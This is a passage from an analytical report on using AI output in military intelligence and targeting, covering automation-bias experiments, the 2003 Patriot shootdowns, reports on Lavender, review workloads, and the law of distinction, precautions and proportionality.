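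### Ethical problems that better sourcing doesn't solve

An assessment can be accurate and well sourced but still unethical, for example because a service searched a whole town's phone records to find out who visits one yard. Blanchard and Taddeo's review of 131 articles from two academic databases groups the ethical challenges under five headings: intrusion; explainability and accountability; bias; authoritarianism and political security; and collaboration and classification.

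One argument for AI is that it intrudes less on people's privacy if software filters their messages and no analyst ever sees them. The intelligence scholars Omand and Phythian call the intrusion in such a case only "potential" and the possible harm to the individual negligible. Blanchard and Taddeo disagree, because the harm may fall on a group or on public institutions and does not depend on anyone knowing about the collection. AI also gives agencies a reason to collect more, because models need large amounts of data. Blanchard and Taddeo therefore recommend that agencies judge whether data is relevant before collecting it rather than during analysis. For the phone records, someone would have to explain why a less intrusive source, such as another satellite picture, would not be enough.

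To make AI explainable, they advise preferring models that people can interpret. They cite Rudin's finding that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features. This advice would help with a table of vehicle movements but much less with raw satellite images, which are not that kind of data. For systems that remain opaque, they recommend regular ethical audits of the software, the decisions around it and the organisation that uses it.

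Bias can enter through a component that nobody thought to question. Blanchard and Taddeo describe EMBERS, an American system that forecast events such as civil unrest from news and social media. One component scored the emotional tone of words using a list that researchers had compiled in the 1990s by asking American college students how English words made them feel. The developers applied the system to Latin America, where translated words may not carry the same feeling. An analyst reading that "public anger is rising" would have had no reason to suspect that the claim rested on American students' reactions. Blanchard and Taddeo recommend that analysts have access to the relevant data and enough training to check it.

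They want agencies to justify each use of AI, and an independent body to assess the justification and share accountability for misuse, to keep democratic uses distinct from authoritarian ones. They also report that analysts worry colleagues will misread early notes on a shared platform as settled conclusions. For example, the analyst's first note on the yard, "launchers?", could reach another headquarters without its question mark.

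The review has limits as a guide for NATO. Most of the literature concerns American agencies, and its authors drew on work on predictive policing and data collection because little existed on intelligence analysis. They also left automation bias and moral responsibility to other research. *Developing an ethical framework for intelligence-AI* (Bellaby, 2026) later offered a way to weigh the harms by linking each level of harm to a level of justification based on anticipatory self-defence. Neither work establishes how a report should describe the AI used to produce it.

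### What decision-makers make of AI

Hughes and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied that question for the British government. They held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials. In January 2024 they ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to a threat to an election, using invented results from an AI classifier.

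The officials examined the AI results much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. They all disliked relying on a model that nobody could interpret, and wanted confirmation from sources they could understand. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would have used the results to start an investigation but not as the only basis for serious action, which was sensible given the base-rate calculation.

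Technical detail helped officials with technical knowledge, who led the discussion, but it kept others quiet. One of them admitted, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend presenting the information in layers, with a main text that any reader can understand and technical information available on request, perhaps in an annex. They also suggest short, optional briefings by experts just before important decisions.

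The participants generally agreed that most final reports need only state that AI was used, because the analyst remains responsible for taking the model's error rates into account in the judgement. More detail can also mislead readers, who may give a tool extra weight simply because the report discusses it at length. If AI played only a minor part, even mentioning it may distract them. When the conclusion depends on the AI output, readers need more detail, and Hughes and colleagues call for official guidance on when reports should include it.

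They also propose that analysts simplify the technical information by reducing detailed measures to the model's accuracy and its past consistency, then combining the two into one rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would feed into the usual terms for likelihood and confidence. A single rating is easy to read, but it could hide the base-rate problem. The detector in the example classifies 98 per cent of the 10,000 vehicles correctly and might do so every month, so it would rate well on both measures. Yet more than four in five of its flags are wrong. A useless model that flagged nothing would be 99.5 per cent accurate. For a report about flagged trucks, the figure to keep is the probability that a flag in that region is correct.

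The exercise was small, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that officials may have behaved differently because researchers were watching. The study excluded operational and tactical decisions, as well as intelligence from allies. A NATO commander deciding about an air-defence alert has less time than a minister and knows less about how the report was made, so she probably needs more than a statement that someone used AI.

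A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center (August 2024) examined how AI affects analysts' ability to meet the American standards and recommended amending them. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA analyst, argues that the American agencies could become obsolete without new investments and policies. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory note that it is unclear how analysts use the uncertainty information that AI models generate, or how it affects their trust. A headquarters should therefore test a format on its own officers before adopting it, for example by giving them the same report with the uncertainty expressed in two ways and asking what they would do.

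How an analyst talks about AI results may matter as much as the format. *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) describes research by Virginia Leavell, conducted outside intelligence work. She found that experts who amplified AI outputs too much risked creating illusions of certainty, while those who moderated the outputs kept their authority. An analyst who tells the commander that the model is usually wrong about single trucks may therefore lose less standing than she fears.

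### What the report should tell its reader

The commander can get what she needs in well under a page. The table shows how a report on the yard might read if the analyst had the satellite picture and an intercepted call from an independent source. All the details are invented.

| What the reader needs | Example |
|---|---|
| Judgement | The eleven trucks are likely to be rocket launchers. |
| Confidence | We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one picture and one intercepted call. |
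| Main alternative | They may be water-drilling rigs. Drilling pipe in the yard would support this. |
| Use of AI | A detection model, version 4.2, flagged the trucks. A language model translated the call and drafted the second paragraph. |
| Sources and dates | Satellite picture, 3 March, 10.40. Intercepted call, 2 March, graded C3. |
| Checks | An analyst examined the original picture and a linguist listened to the call. We did not count a second ally's report because it may rest on the same picture. |
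| Person who answers for the judgement | Senior analyst, service number 0417, on duty until 18.00 |

An annex can give the detector's error rates, the assumed base rate, and the results if the base rate is higher or lower than assumed. A reader with five minutes can skip it, but an officer deciding whether to move an air-defence unit may want her staff to go through it.

The line describing how the report was checked is the most useful and the easiest to fake. A commander who reads "A human reviewed this report" can't tell whether the reviewer looked at the picture or only corrected the punctuation. The line should list what the reviewer looked at and what nobody could check. An analyst who has to write "we have not seen the original picture" will sometimes ask for it.

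An ally may have to keep the analyst's name secret, but a service number is enough if the commander can reach the analyst and an inquiry can later identify them. The analyst should sign only after reading the final version, including any changes made for release to allies. Otherwise, the signature could endorse a judgement the analyst never made, for example if the disclosure officer's software shortens "likely to be rocket launchers" to "rocket launchers".

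Signs that the format has become a formality include the same sentence about AI in every report, sources that the signing analyst cannot open, and a month of reports in which nobody wrote that a check was impossible. A supervisor can test this in ten minutes by choosing one sentence from yesterday's report and asking the analyst to show the evidence for it.

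## Checking a machine's recommendation

Suppose the software labels the eleven trucks and also recommends adding the yard to a list of targets. A reviewer can approve or reject the recommendation. If she would approve whatever the software proposed, her approval only adds her name to the log. Her review can protect the drilling crew only if her decision depends on whether the recommendation is right.

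Recent experiments with soldiers and cadets found less blind trust in machines than much of the writing on military AI assumes, and one found too little trust. But the participants worked under easier conditions than a wartime staff, which may have hundreds of cases to get through and a commander who wants more targets.

### Why an approval may add nothing

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to approve a wrong recommendation, and more reliable software can make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has checked 200 recommendations and found nothing wrong has little reason to check the next one carefully.

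Frequent errors from an unreliable machine can also make its operators less attentive. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, describes a radiation-therapy machine that often stopped and displayed a poorly explained error message. Operators pressed P to proceed dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the machine really malfunctioned, one of them kept restarting it and unknowingly delivered repeated overdoses.

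A reviewer may also have too little time to check a recommendation. Viveros Álvarez (2024) argues in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that software which mass-produces targets can reduce human judgement to pressing a button. This could happen even to an alert reviewer with no automation bias, if she has one minute to read a file that takes ten.

More time won't help a reviewer much if everything she can consult comes from software. In the Gaza war, Israeli forces used data-mining software to estimate how many civilians a bombing might harm, according to two people quoted by the NZ Herald. The software combined image recognition on drone footage with signals from mobile phones. A reviewer who compared a software-generated target with such an estimate would be checking one program's output against another's.

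A reviewer's own assumptions can also hide an error. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Greipl discusses software that looks for threats in how people walk or behave. It may flag a disabled civilian whose way of moving was not in its training data. A reviewer who finds the same movements suspicious probably won't notice the mistake.

Agreeing may also be safer for her career. If she rejects the recommendation and a rocket from the yard kills someone, people will ask why she overruled the software. If she approves it and the strike kills the drillers, she can say she followed procedure. A commander who counts approved targets per shift adds to this pressure, even without telling her to approve a bad one.

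### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when there is evidence that the machine is more reliable. Whether rejecting the advice is cautious depends on what the machine advised. If the software classifies the trucks as drilling rigs and a suspicious reviewer overrules it, the result could be a strike that kills the crew.

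In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. Ding (2024) lists the disaster among four cases in which software development choices were central to the risk of an accident, so blaming only the crew's distrust would be too simple.

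Telling reviewers to be more sceptical only partly solves the problem. They will reject more bad recommendations, but also more good ones, unless they get better at distinguishing the two.

### Experiments on trust in AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

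Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, their likelihood of changing depended on their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to 25 per cent in the middle and fell to 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But the advice was randomly right or wrong, so changing an answer was sometimes right, and a low rate of change could reflect good judgement or stubbornness.

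#### Cadets compared with the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, offering a small amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

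Participants learned to identify the aircraft by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In each test round they had ten or seven seconds to give a first answer, and the features were partly hidden in the picture. In the five harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden.

After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice from a source that the survey described as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. They then confirmed or changed their answer. In about one round in nine, they got no advice and could not change their answer.

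| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer, of all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, of easier rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, of easier rounds | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

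The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. The predicted chances in the fourth row allow for differences in AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for these chances are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source was well tested as when it was still undergoing testing. Whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference. In the matched public sample, neither factor made a significant difference. Cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but more doubtful that AI is more accurate than people.

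Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that algorithm aversion was equally common in both groups is doubtful. They base it on the last row of the table, but the totals seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The design should have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice for the cadets and 1,560 for the public, close to the totals in the table. If the totals do include rounds with agreement, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected good advice. The figures for wrong advice don't have this problem, because they count only people who switched to a wrong answer.

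The study also can't establish that military training caused the cadets' advantage. AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis separated cadets from the public. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because identifying an aircraft from its shape doesn't depend on knowing about technology.

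The experiment did not test whether people miss what a machine fails to report. The advice was also wrong about half the time, while a system that a headquarters had approved would usually be right. Lyell and Coiera's findings suggest that automation bias would be worse with such a system.

#### Trainee officers and serving soldiers

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner operating a remote weapon and watched 12 clips, each about 20 seconds long, of a stranger approaching friendly troops. They had to shoot or hold fire. Some clips had labels imitating the output of image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

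Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels made a statistically significant difference to the decisions. In one set of clips, participants made many more wrong decisions when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle, and correct labels did not measurably help. Dobos and colleagues had told participants that the labels might be wrong, which may explain why they relied on their own eyes. The experiment had only 81 participants, so it could also have missed a modest effect.

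The largest experiment with military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026). It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software, especially if they expected heavy civilian harm. More detailed information removed the gap. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

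The difference between responses to human and machine sources measures relative trust. An experiment can show whether reviewers catch errors only if it also varies whether the recommendation is right, as the American and Australian experiments did. Together, the three experiments are good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to machines. They are weaker evidence about how soldiers behave in the middle of a long shift, because the cadets judged only ten aircraft or twelve clips.

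### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence missile system. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises it, so it works like decision support. In automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it, which is much closer to an autonomous weapon. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it shot down two allied aircraft, one British and one American.

The British aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) coming straight at the battery. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, including many that Iraq was not known to have. The Tornado's identification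 system did not reply to the battery's signal, probably because of a power failure that the aircrew could not see.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for another identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

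The crew had followed the rules of engagement. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. It listed all of these problems and the route the aircraft had to fly as contributory factors, and did not single out the crew's trust in the system as the cause.

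After this shooting, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. On 2 April, the missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The officer had the power to withhold fire but either did not know or did not remember what the order would do.

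Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later work on operator vigilance, had warned about such failures in an unpublished paper in 1992. An Army general described the difficulty of staying alert as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, but Hawley thought it was unwarranted because the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them.

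Ding disagrees about the main cause. He argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the computer malfunction, which he attributes to the distance between the Patriot's users and its software contractors. Both explanations can be partly right. Narrower criteria might have kept the Tornado from appearing as a missile, and a crew with more information might have caught the error. A headquarters that relies on reviewers should still fix the software, so that they have fewer errors to catch when they have only a minute to decide.

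CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of AEGIS. It finds that an organisation's training, procedures and doctrine can build in automation bias, and that accidents can still happen when efforts to reduce the bias succeed. The Army has since added more oversight of decisions to fire and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened their training.

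### Lavender and the 20-second review

*Black Box Warfare* found that soldiers distrust AI, but a reader commenting on Schneier's post noticed that the paper also repeats reports that Israeli operators trusted a system called Lavender enough to approve its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Lavender reportedly identified more than 37,000 people as potential targets in the early weeks of the Gaza war.

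The claim comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers interviewed by +972 Magazine in April 2024. They said the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and six reviewers working eight-hour days could finish in less than a week.

The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify people as militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal requirements. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* states the principle that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They believe the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence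 commanders had chosen to accept.

Public evidence is not enough to establish how long the reviews took. A log of each decision, including the material the reviewer opened, could establish this, but the military has not released one. The principle that a commander decides allows for either a careful review or a hasty one.

In the explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer, commanders knowingly accepted a certain error rate and a short check. If so, an officer who approved a name in 20 seconds was following policy and may have had no automation bias, and those who set the policy would be answerable. This could also help explain why soldiers might distrust a machine in an experiment but approve its suggestions on duty, where their orders may require it.

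### How volume changes the check

A growing workload can quickly undermine a review. Suppose six reviewers each work eight hours a day, without breaks, and the software is wrong in 10 per cent of its recommendations.

| | 300 recommendations a day | 3,000 recommendations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each | 9.6 minutes | 58 seconds |
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 300 |
| Wrong ones left if reviewers catch 80% | 6 | 60 |
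| Wrong ones left if reviewers catch 30% | 21 | 210 |

Assuming 10 per cent of a machine's recommendations are wrong, reviewers might catch 80 per cent of the errors when they have 9.6 minutes for each recommendation, but only 30 per cent when they have 58 seconds. If the number of recommendations then rises tenfold, from 300 to 3,000, and reduces review time accordingly, the number of missed errors rises from 6 to 210, which is 35 times as many. Even if reviewers approve every correct recommendation, about 7 per cent of what they approve will be wrong, compared with 10 per cent without review.

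The catch rates are invented, and a headquarters would have to measure its own. But increases in volume on this scale are plausible. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day.

The headquarters could keep the original 9.6 minutes by employing 60 reviewers, but that would use up much of the labour the software was supposed to save. With fewer reviewers, it could instead divide the time unequally. If reviewers spent 30 seconds on each of 2,700 routine recommendations, they would have about five minutes for each of the other 300. People should sort the cases by how much harm a mistake could do. If they sorted by the software's confidence score instead, the mistakes with the highest scores would get the least attention.

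The software can free reviewers for harder questions if the number of recommendations stays the same. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that users will leave technical details to the system and spend more time on matters such as compliance with the law. If the headquarters instead uses the saved time to process more targets, the reviewers gain no extra time for such matters.

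### Comparing the remedies

Few of the possible remedies have good evidence from military work, and all of them cost time, staff or missed opportunities.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, so they can't show how much it helps | Up to twice the work on each case | Reviewers may cling to a wrong first answer |
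| A second source | The British inquiry thought a wider air picture would probably have helped the Patriot crew | Waiting for a picture or a call | Both sources may rest on the same observation |
| Planted errors | Airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons, but there is little public evidence from targeting | Staff to prepare realistic cases | A planted target could reach a real target list |
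| A cap on volume | Arithmetic more than experiments | Some real targets wait or escape | Commanders may lift it in a crisis |
| Explanations | They removed the gap in trust between AI and human sources in the Israeli experiment | Time to read them | They may make wrong recommendations more convincing |
| Training | Cadets followed less wrong advice, though perhaps for other reasons | Time away from duty | It may teach trust, as it did with Patriot |
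| The right to refuse | Participants in the delivery-drone experiment rarely used a refusal that led nowhere | Delay, and some wrong refusals | Refusing may harm a career |

A cap is the best place to start, because most of the other remedies need the time it frees up. It works only if recommendations still unreviewed at the end of the shift expire. If they go through automatically, some recommendations that would have been reviewed without the cap are approved with no review. Greipl thinks that time limits and other rules that make people engage with the output may help but are unlikely to be enough, because assumptions also enter when developers design the system and choose its data.

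The reviewer could easily judge the picture of the yard before seeing the software's label. She would look at the unmarked picture and write "launcher", "rig" or "can't tell", with a reason. Her judgement would not be fully independent, because she would know that the software had selected the picture for some reason. Mixing in pictures that it did not select would help. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about an output and verify it independently.

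The same review found that explanations that are too simple or demand too much thought can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A useful explanation points to something the reviewer can check. If it reads "The frame on the fourth truck matches a launch rail" and links to the original picture, she can examine the frame herself. If she sees only "94 per cent confidence", she doesn't know which part of the picture to check.

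Checking a recommendation against a second source takes the most time, so a headquarters may have to reserve that check for recommendations that could get someone killed. The reviewer's right to refuse also matters most in those cases. The reviewer's superior should not be able to reverse a refusal without giving a written reason.

### Measuring whether review is real

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is the easiest figure to collect. If it is zero over thousands of recommendations, either the software is almost perfect or nobody is checking it. But a higher rate doesn't prove that the review works. Suppose 3,000 recommendations include 300 wrong ones, and a reviewer rejects every tenth without reading it. She rejects 300, as a perfect reviewer would, but only about 30 of them are wrong. A quota for rejections would encourage this behaviour.

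Planted cases provide better evidence, as long as they include correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. The headquarters can then score a reviewer by taking the percentage of wrong recommendations she rejects and subtracting the percentage of correct ones she rejects. A reviewer who rejects 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the correct ones scores 75. A reviewer who rejects every tenth case, or every case, scores about zero.

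This score can mislead too. Catching 16 of 20 planted errors gives a score of 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. Reviewers may also recognise crude planted errors or warn one another about them. Real errors that the headquarters has already found make better test cases, though they don't cover kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet. The platform must automatically withdraw every planted target before an approval can reach anyone with a weapon.

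Decision times are useful mainly for exposing bad reviews. If a file takes five minutes to read and the median approval takes 20 seconds, most reviewers aren't reading it. Long times are weaker evidence of a careful review, because a reviewer can leave a file open while she answers the telephone. A log of the pictures and reports she opened is more informative, but it becomes less so once reviewers learn to open everything without reading it.

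A headquarters can measure the software's influence directly by giving the same 50 cases to two groups of reviewers and showing the recommendations to only one group. If that group does worse on the cases where the software was wrong, the recommendations are leading its members into error. If it does no better on the cases where the software was right, its members may be ignoring good advice. The test takes reviewers away from their normal work, and reviewers who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than they are on a night shift.

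Later evidence is the most realistic check on decisions, but it arrives slowly and unevenly. An attack on the wrong yard may lead to an inquiry, but if a reviewer dismisses a real launcher, nobody may ever look at it again. The headquarters should therefore follow up a random sample of rejected recommendations as well as approved ones.

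## Using AI output in a decision to attack

Even a careful reviewer can only tell the commander that the eleven trucks are probably launchers. Whether anyone may lawfully attack them also depends on who else would be hurt, what the attack would achieve and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. A NATO commander has to decide this within a set procedure.

### The targeting cycle

A targeting cycle is the series of steps a military follows to choose, check, approve, attack and reassess targets. The November 2021 edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* sets out six phases. Its description of them does not mention AI, so the third column of this table gives examples of what software could supply.

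| Phase | What happens | What AI could supply | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Guidance | The North Atlantic Council approves kinds of target, and the commander sets objectives | Forecasts of what attacking each kind would achieve | Which kinds of target to consider, and which places to leave alone |
| 2. Target development | Staff identify possible targets, and a board validates them | Labels on pictures, links between reports, ranked lists | Whether this object is a military objective |
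| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff match targets with weapons and estimate civilian harm | Weapon options and casualty estimates | Which way of attacking would harm civilians least |
| 4. Commander's decision | The commander approves a list in order of priority and assigns forces | Suggested priorities and summaries | Whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive |
| 5. Execution | Units plan and carry out the attack | New positions, or an alert that people have arrived | Whether to go ahead or cancel |
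| 6. Assessment | Staff measure the effects, including civilian casualties | Comparisons of pictures from before and after | Whether the target was what they thought it was |

The Utrecht law scholar Jessica Dorsey writes in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) that militaries are introducing AI mainly into target development, capabilities analysis and execution. Software may therefore have shaped most of what the commander reads before she makes her decision in phase 4.

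NATO requires a legal assessment before any engagement, so adding a target to a list does not authorise an attack on it. Legal advisers review the targets and can ask for more intelligence, but the commander remains responsible. Phase 2 also produces a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals. Software can introduce harmful errors there too, for example by merging two records and dropping a clinic from the list.

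The full targeting cycle suits targets that are expected to stay in place, such as a bridge. For targets that turn up unexpectedly, NATO uses dynamic targeting, which fits the remaining steps into current operations, usually the present 24 hours. Fast software is most useful in these cases, which are also when staff are most likely to skip a step.

### Distinction, precautions and proportionality

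The principle of distinction requires forces to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Rocket launchers meet this test. A drilling rig normally doesn't, but it might if it is drilling a well for an army camp. Even if an AI model never confused rigs with launchers, identifying a rig would not show whom the well was for. If there is doubt about whether an object that normally serves civilians is contributing to military action, NATO's doctrine is to presume that it is not.

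The duty to take precautions in attack means doing everything feasible to verify a target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. Commanders must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A broader duty to take constant care to spare civilians applies throughout military operations, including planning.

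Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (Dorsey, 2025) argues that this rule is a final safeguard, which applies to the harm a commander still expects after taking all feasible precautions. If an attack by day would probably kill two passers-by, and an attack by night would achieve the same result and kill nobody, the commander must wait for night, even if two deaths would not have been excessive. A file that records only "two deaths, not excessive" does not show whether anyone could have avoided them.

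The legal test for a decision to attack is what a reasonable commander, properly trained and acting in good faith, would have concluded from the information available at the time. This leaves wide room for judgement, and two reasonable commanders may disagree. A careful decision can be lawful even if it ends in a terrible mistake. Hitting a genuine military target does not make a reckless decision lawful.

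NATO expects those who carry out an attack to rely on the facts they have and those they "should reasonably have obtained", not only on what the screen shows. So a commander can't defend herself simply by pointing out that the software gave her the wrong answer.

### When relying on the software is unreasonable

Commanders routinely rely on radar, maps and other people's reports, and relying on AI output isn't careless in itself either. It becomes careless when the commander knows, or should know, of a reason why a particular output can't support the decision at hand.

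A known error rate can be such a reason. The detector in the earlier example was wrong about more than four in five of the trucks it flagged in ordinary traffic. A commander who attacked because of one such flag could not claim the "reasonable certainty" that NATO's doctrine expects of an identification. The doctrine does not set a percentage for that phrase. Even if 98 per cent of flags are right, she still has to make any further feasible check.

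Sometimes nobody knows an AI system's error rate. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that testers can assess AI systems only partially, and that forces can't comply with the law if they field a system whose behaviour they don't understand well enough. This argument seems too strict for a label that an analyst can compare with the original picture, but it is more convincing for a casualty estimate that nobody at the headquarters can check in any other way.

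Using a model in untested conditions has the same effect, and conditions can change even if the headquarters does nothing new. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in armed conflict, explains how this happens in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of April 2025. Once fighting starts, each side changes its tactics to surprise the other, so pre-war training data may quickly become unrepresentative.

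How quickly information becomes too old to use depends on the target. A bridge stays where it is, but trucks can leave in minutes, and a building's use can change while its outline stays the same. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue with the Minab strike in mind that identifying targets from information known to be outdated is arguably reckless rather than a genuine accident. They also point out that knowledge gets lost between people. An analyst may have noted that nobody had checked a record since 2019, while the commander saw only a summary without the note. If the commander could have opened the record with one click, she probably should have known. If the platform hid the record, more of the blame belongs to whoever accepted the platform.

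The hardest cases are those in which nobody made a check because there was no time. Suppose a drone could look at the yard in twenty minutes. If the trucks seem about to fire on a town, twenty minutes may be too long to wait. But if the headquarters set the deadline because it wants to attack 300 targets by evening, it could have chosen a later one. Human Rights Watch holds that a force can't deliberately shorten the time for precautions and then use the lack of time to excuse not taking them.

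The duty to verify applies to each target, and a force that can't check 300 targets in a day can usually attack fewer. Speed is sometimes a military advantage, because an enemy under attack everywhere at once can't hide its launchers, and that advantage is one of the circumstances that determine how much checking is feasible. In judging feasibility, it helps to ask whether the enemy or the headquarters set the deadline.

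Woodcock and Dorsey worry that fast operations will gradually change the legal standard. If most commanders approve targets in two minutes, a court or an inquiry may start to assume that a reasonable commander would do the same. One protection is to judge a skipped check by how burdensome it would have been and what it would probably have revealed, and to give little weight to how many other headquarters skip it.

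### The argument that software turns proportionality into a calculation

Many people assume that decision support is fairly harmless because a person still decides. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute this. Using reports about Israeli systems in Gaza, they argue that software increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that matter legally. Their joint article concentrates on precautions. Dorsey develops the argument about proportionality in her own two papers, and its main steps are these:

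1. Whether civilian harm would be excessive is a judgement about one particular attack. No formula converts deaths and military advantage into a common unit.
2. Decision-support systems work with what someone has turned into data, and they produce scores, rankings and estimates.
3. Militaries already tend to treat such numbers as answers to legal questions.
4. A number that a commander sees early pulls her later judgement towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. She may also trust the software too much, and lose the skill of judging without it.
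5. Speed and volume leave her less time to consider what the number omits.
6. She will therefore tend to ask whether the number is acceptable instead of whether the harm would be excessive, and will approve some unlawful attacks.

The first step is widely accepted. NATO's doctrine describes its method of estimating civilian harm as a tool to "aid and not replace" the commander's judgement.

Dorsey's main example of the third is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which American forces and some of their allies have used. A commander could approve an attack without asking a superior if the number of expected civilian deaths was below this value. The value was sometimes zero and reportedly as high as thirty. Dorsey thinks such a figure made civilian deaths below it seem acceptable in advance.

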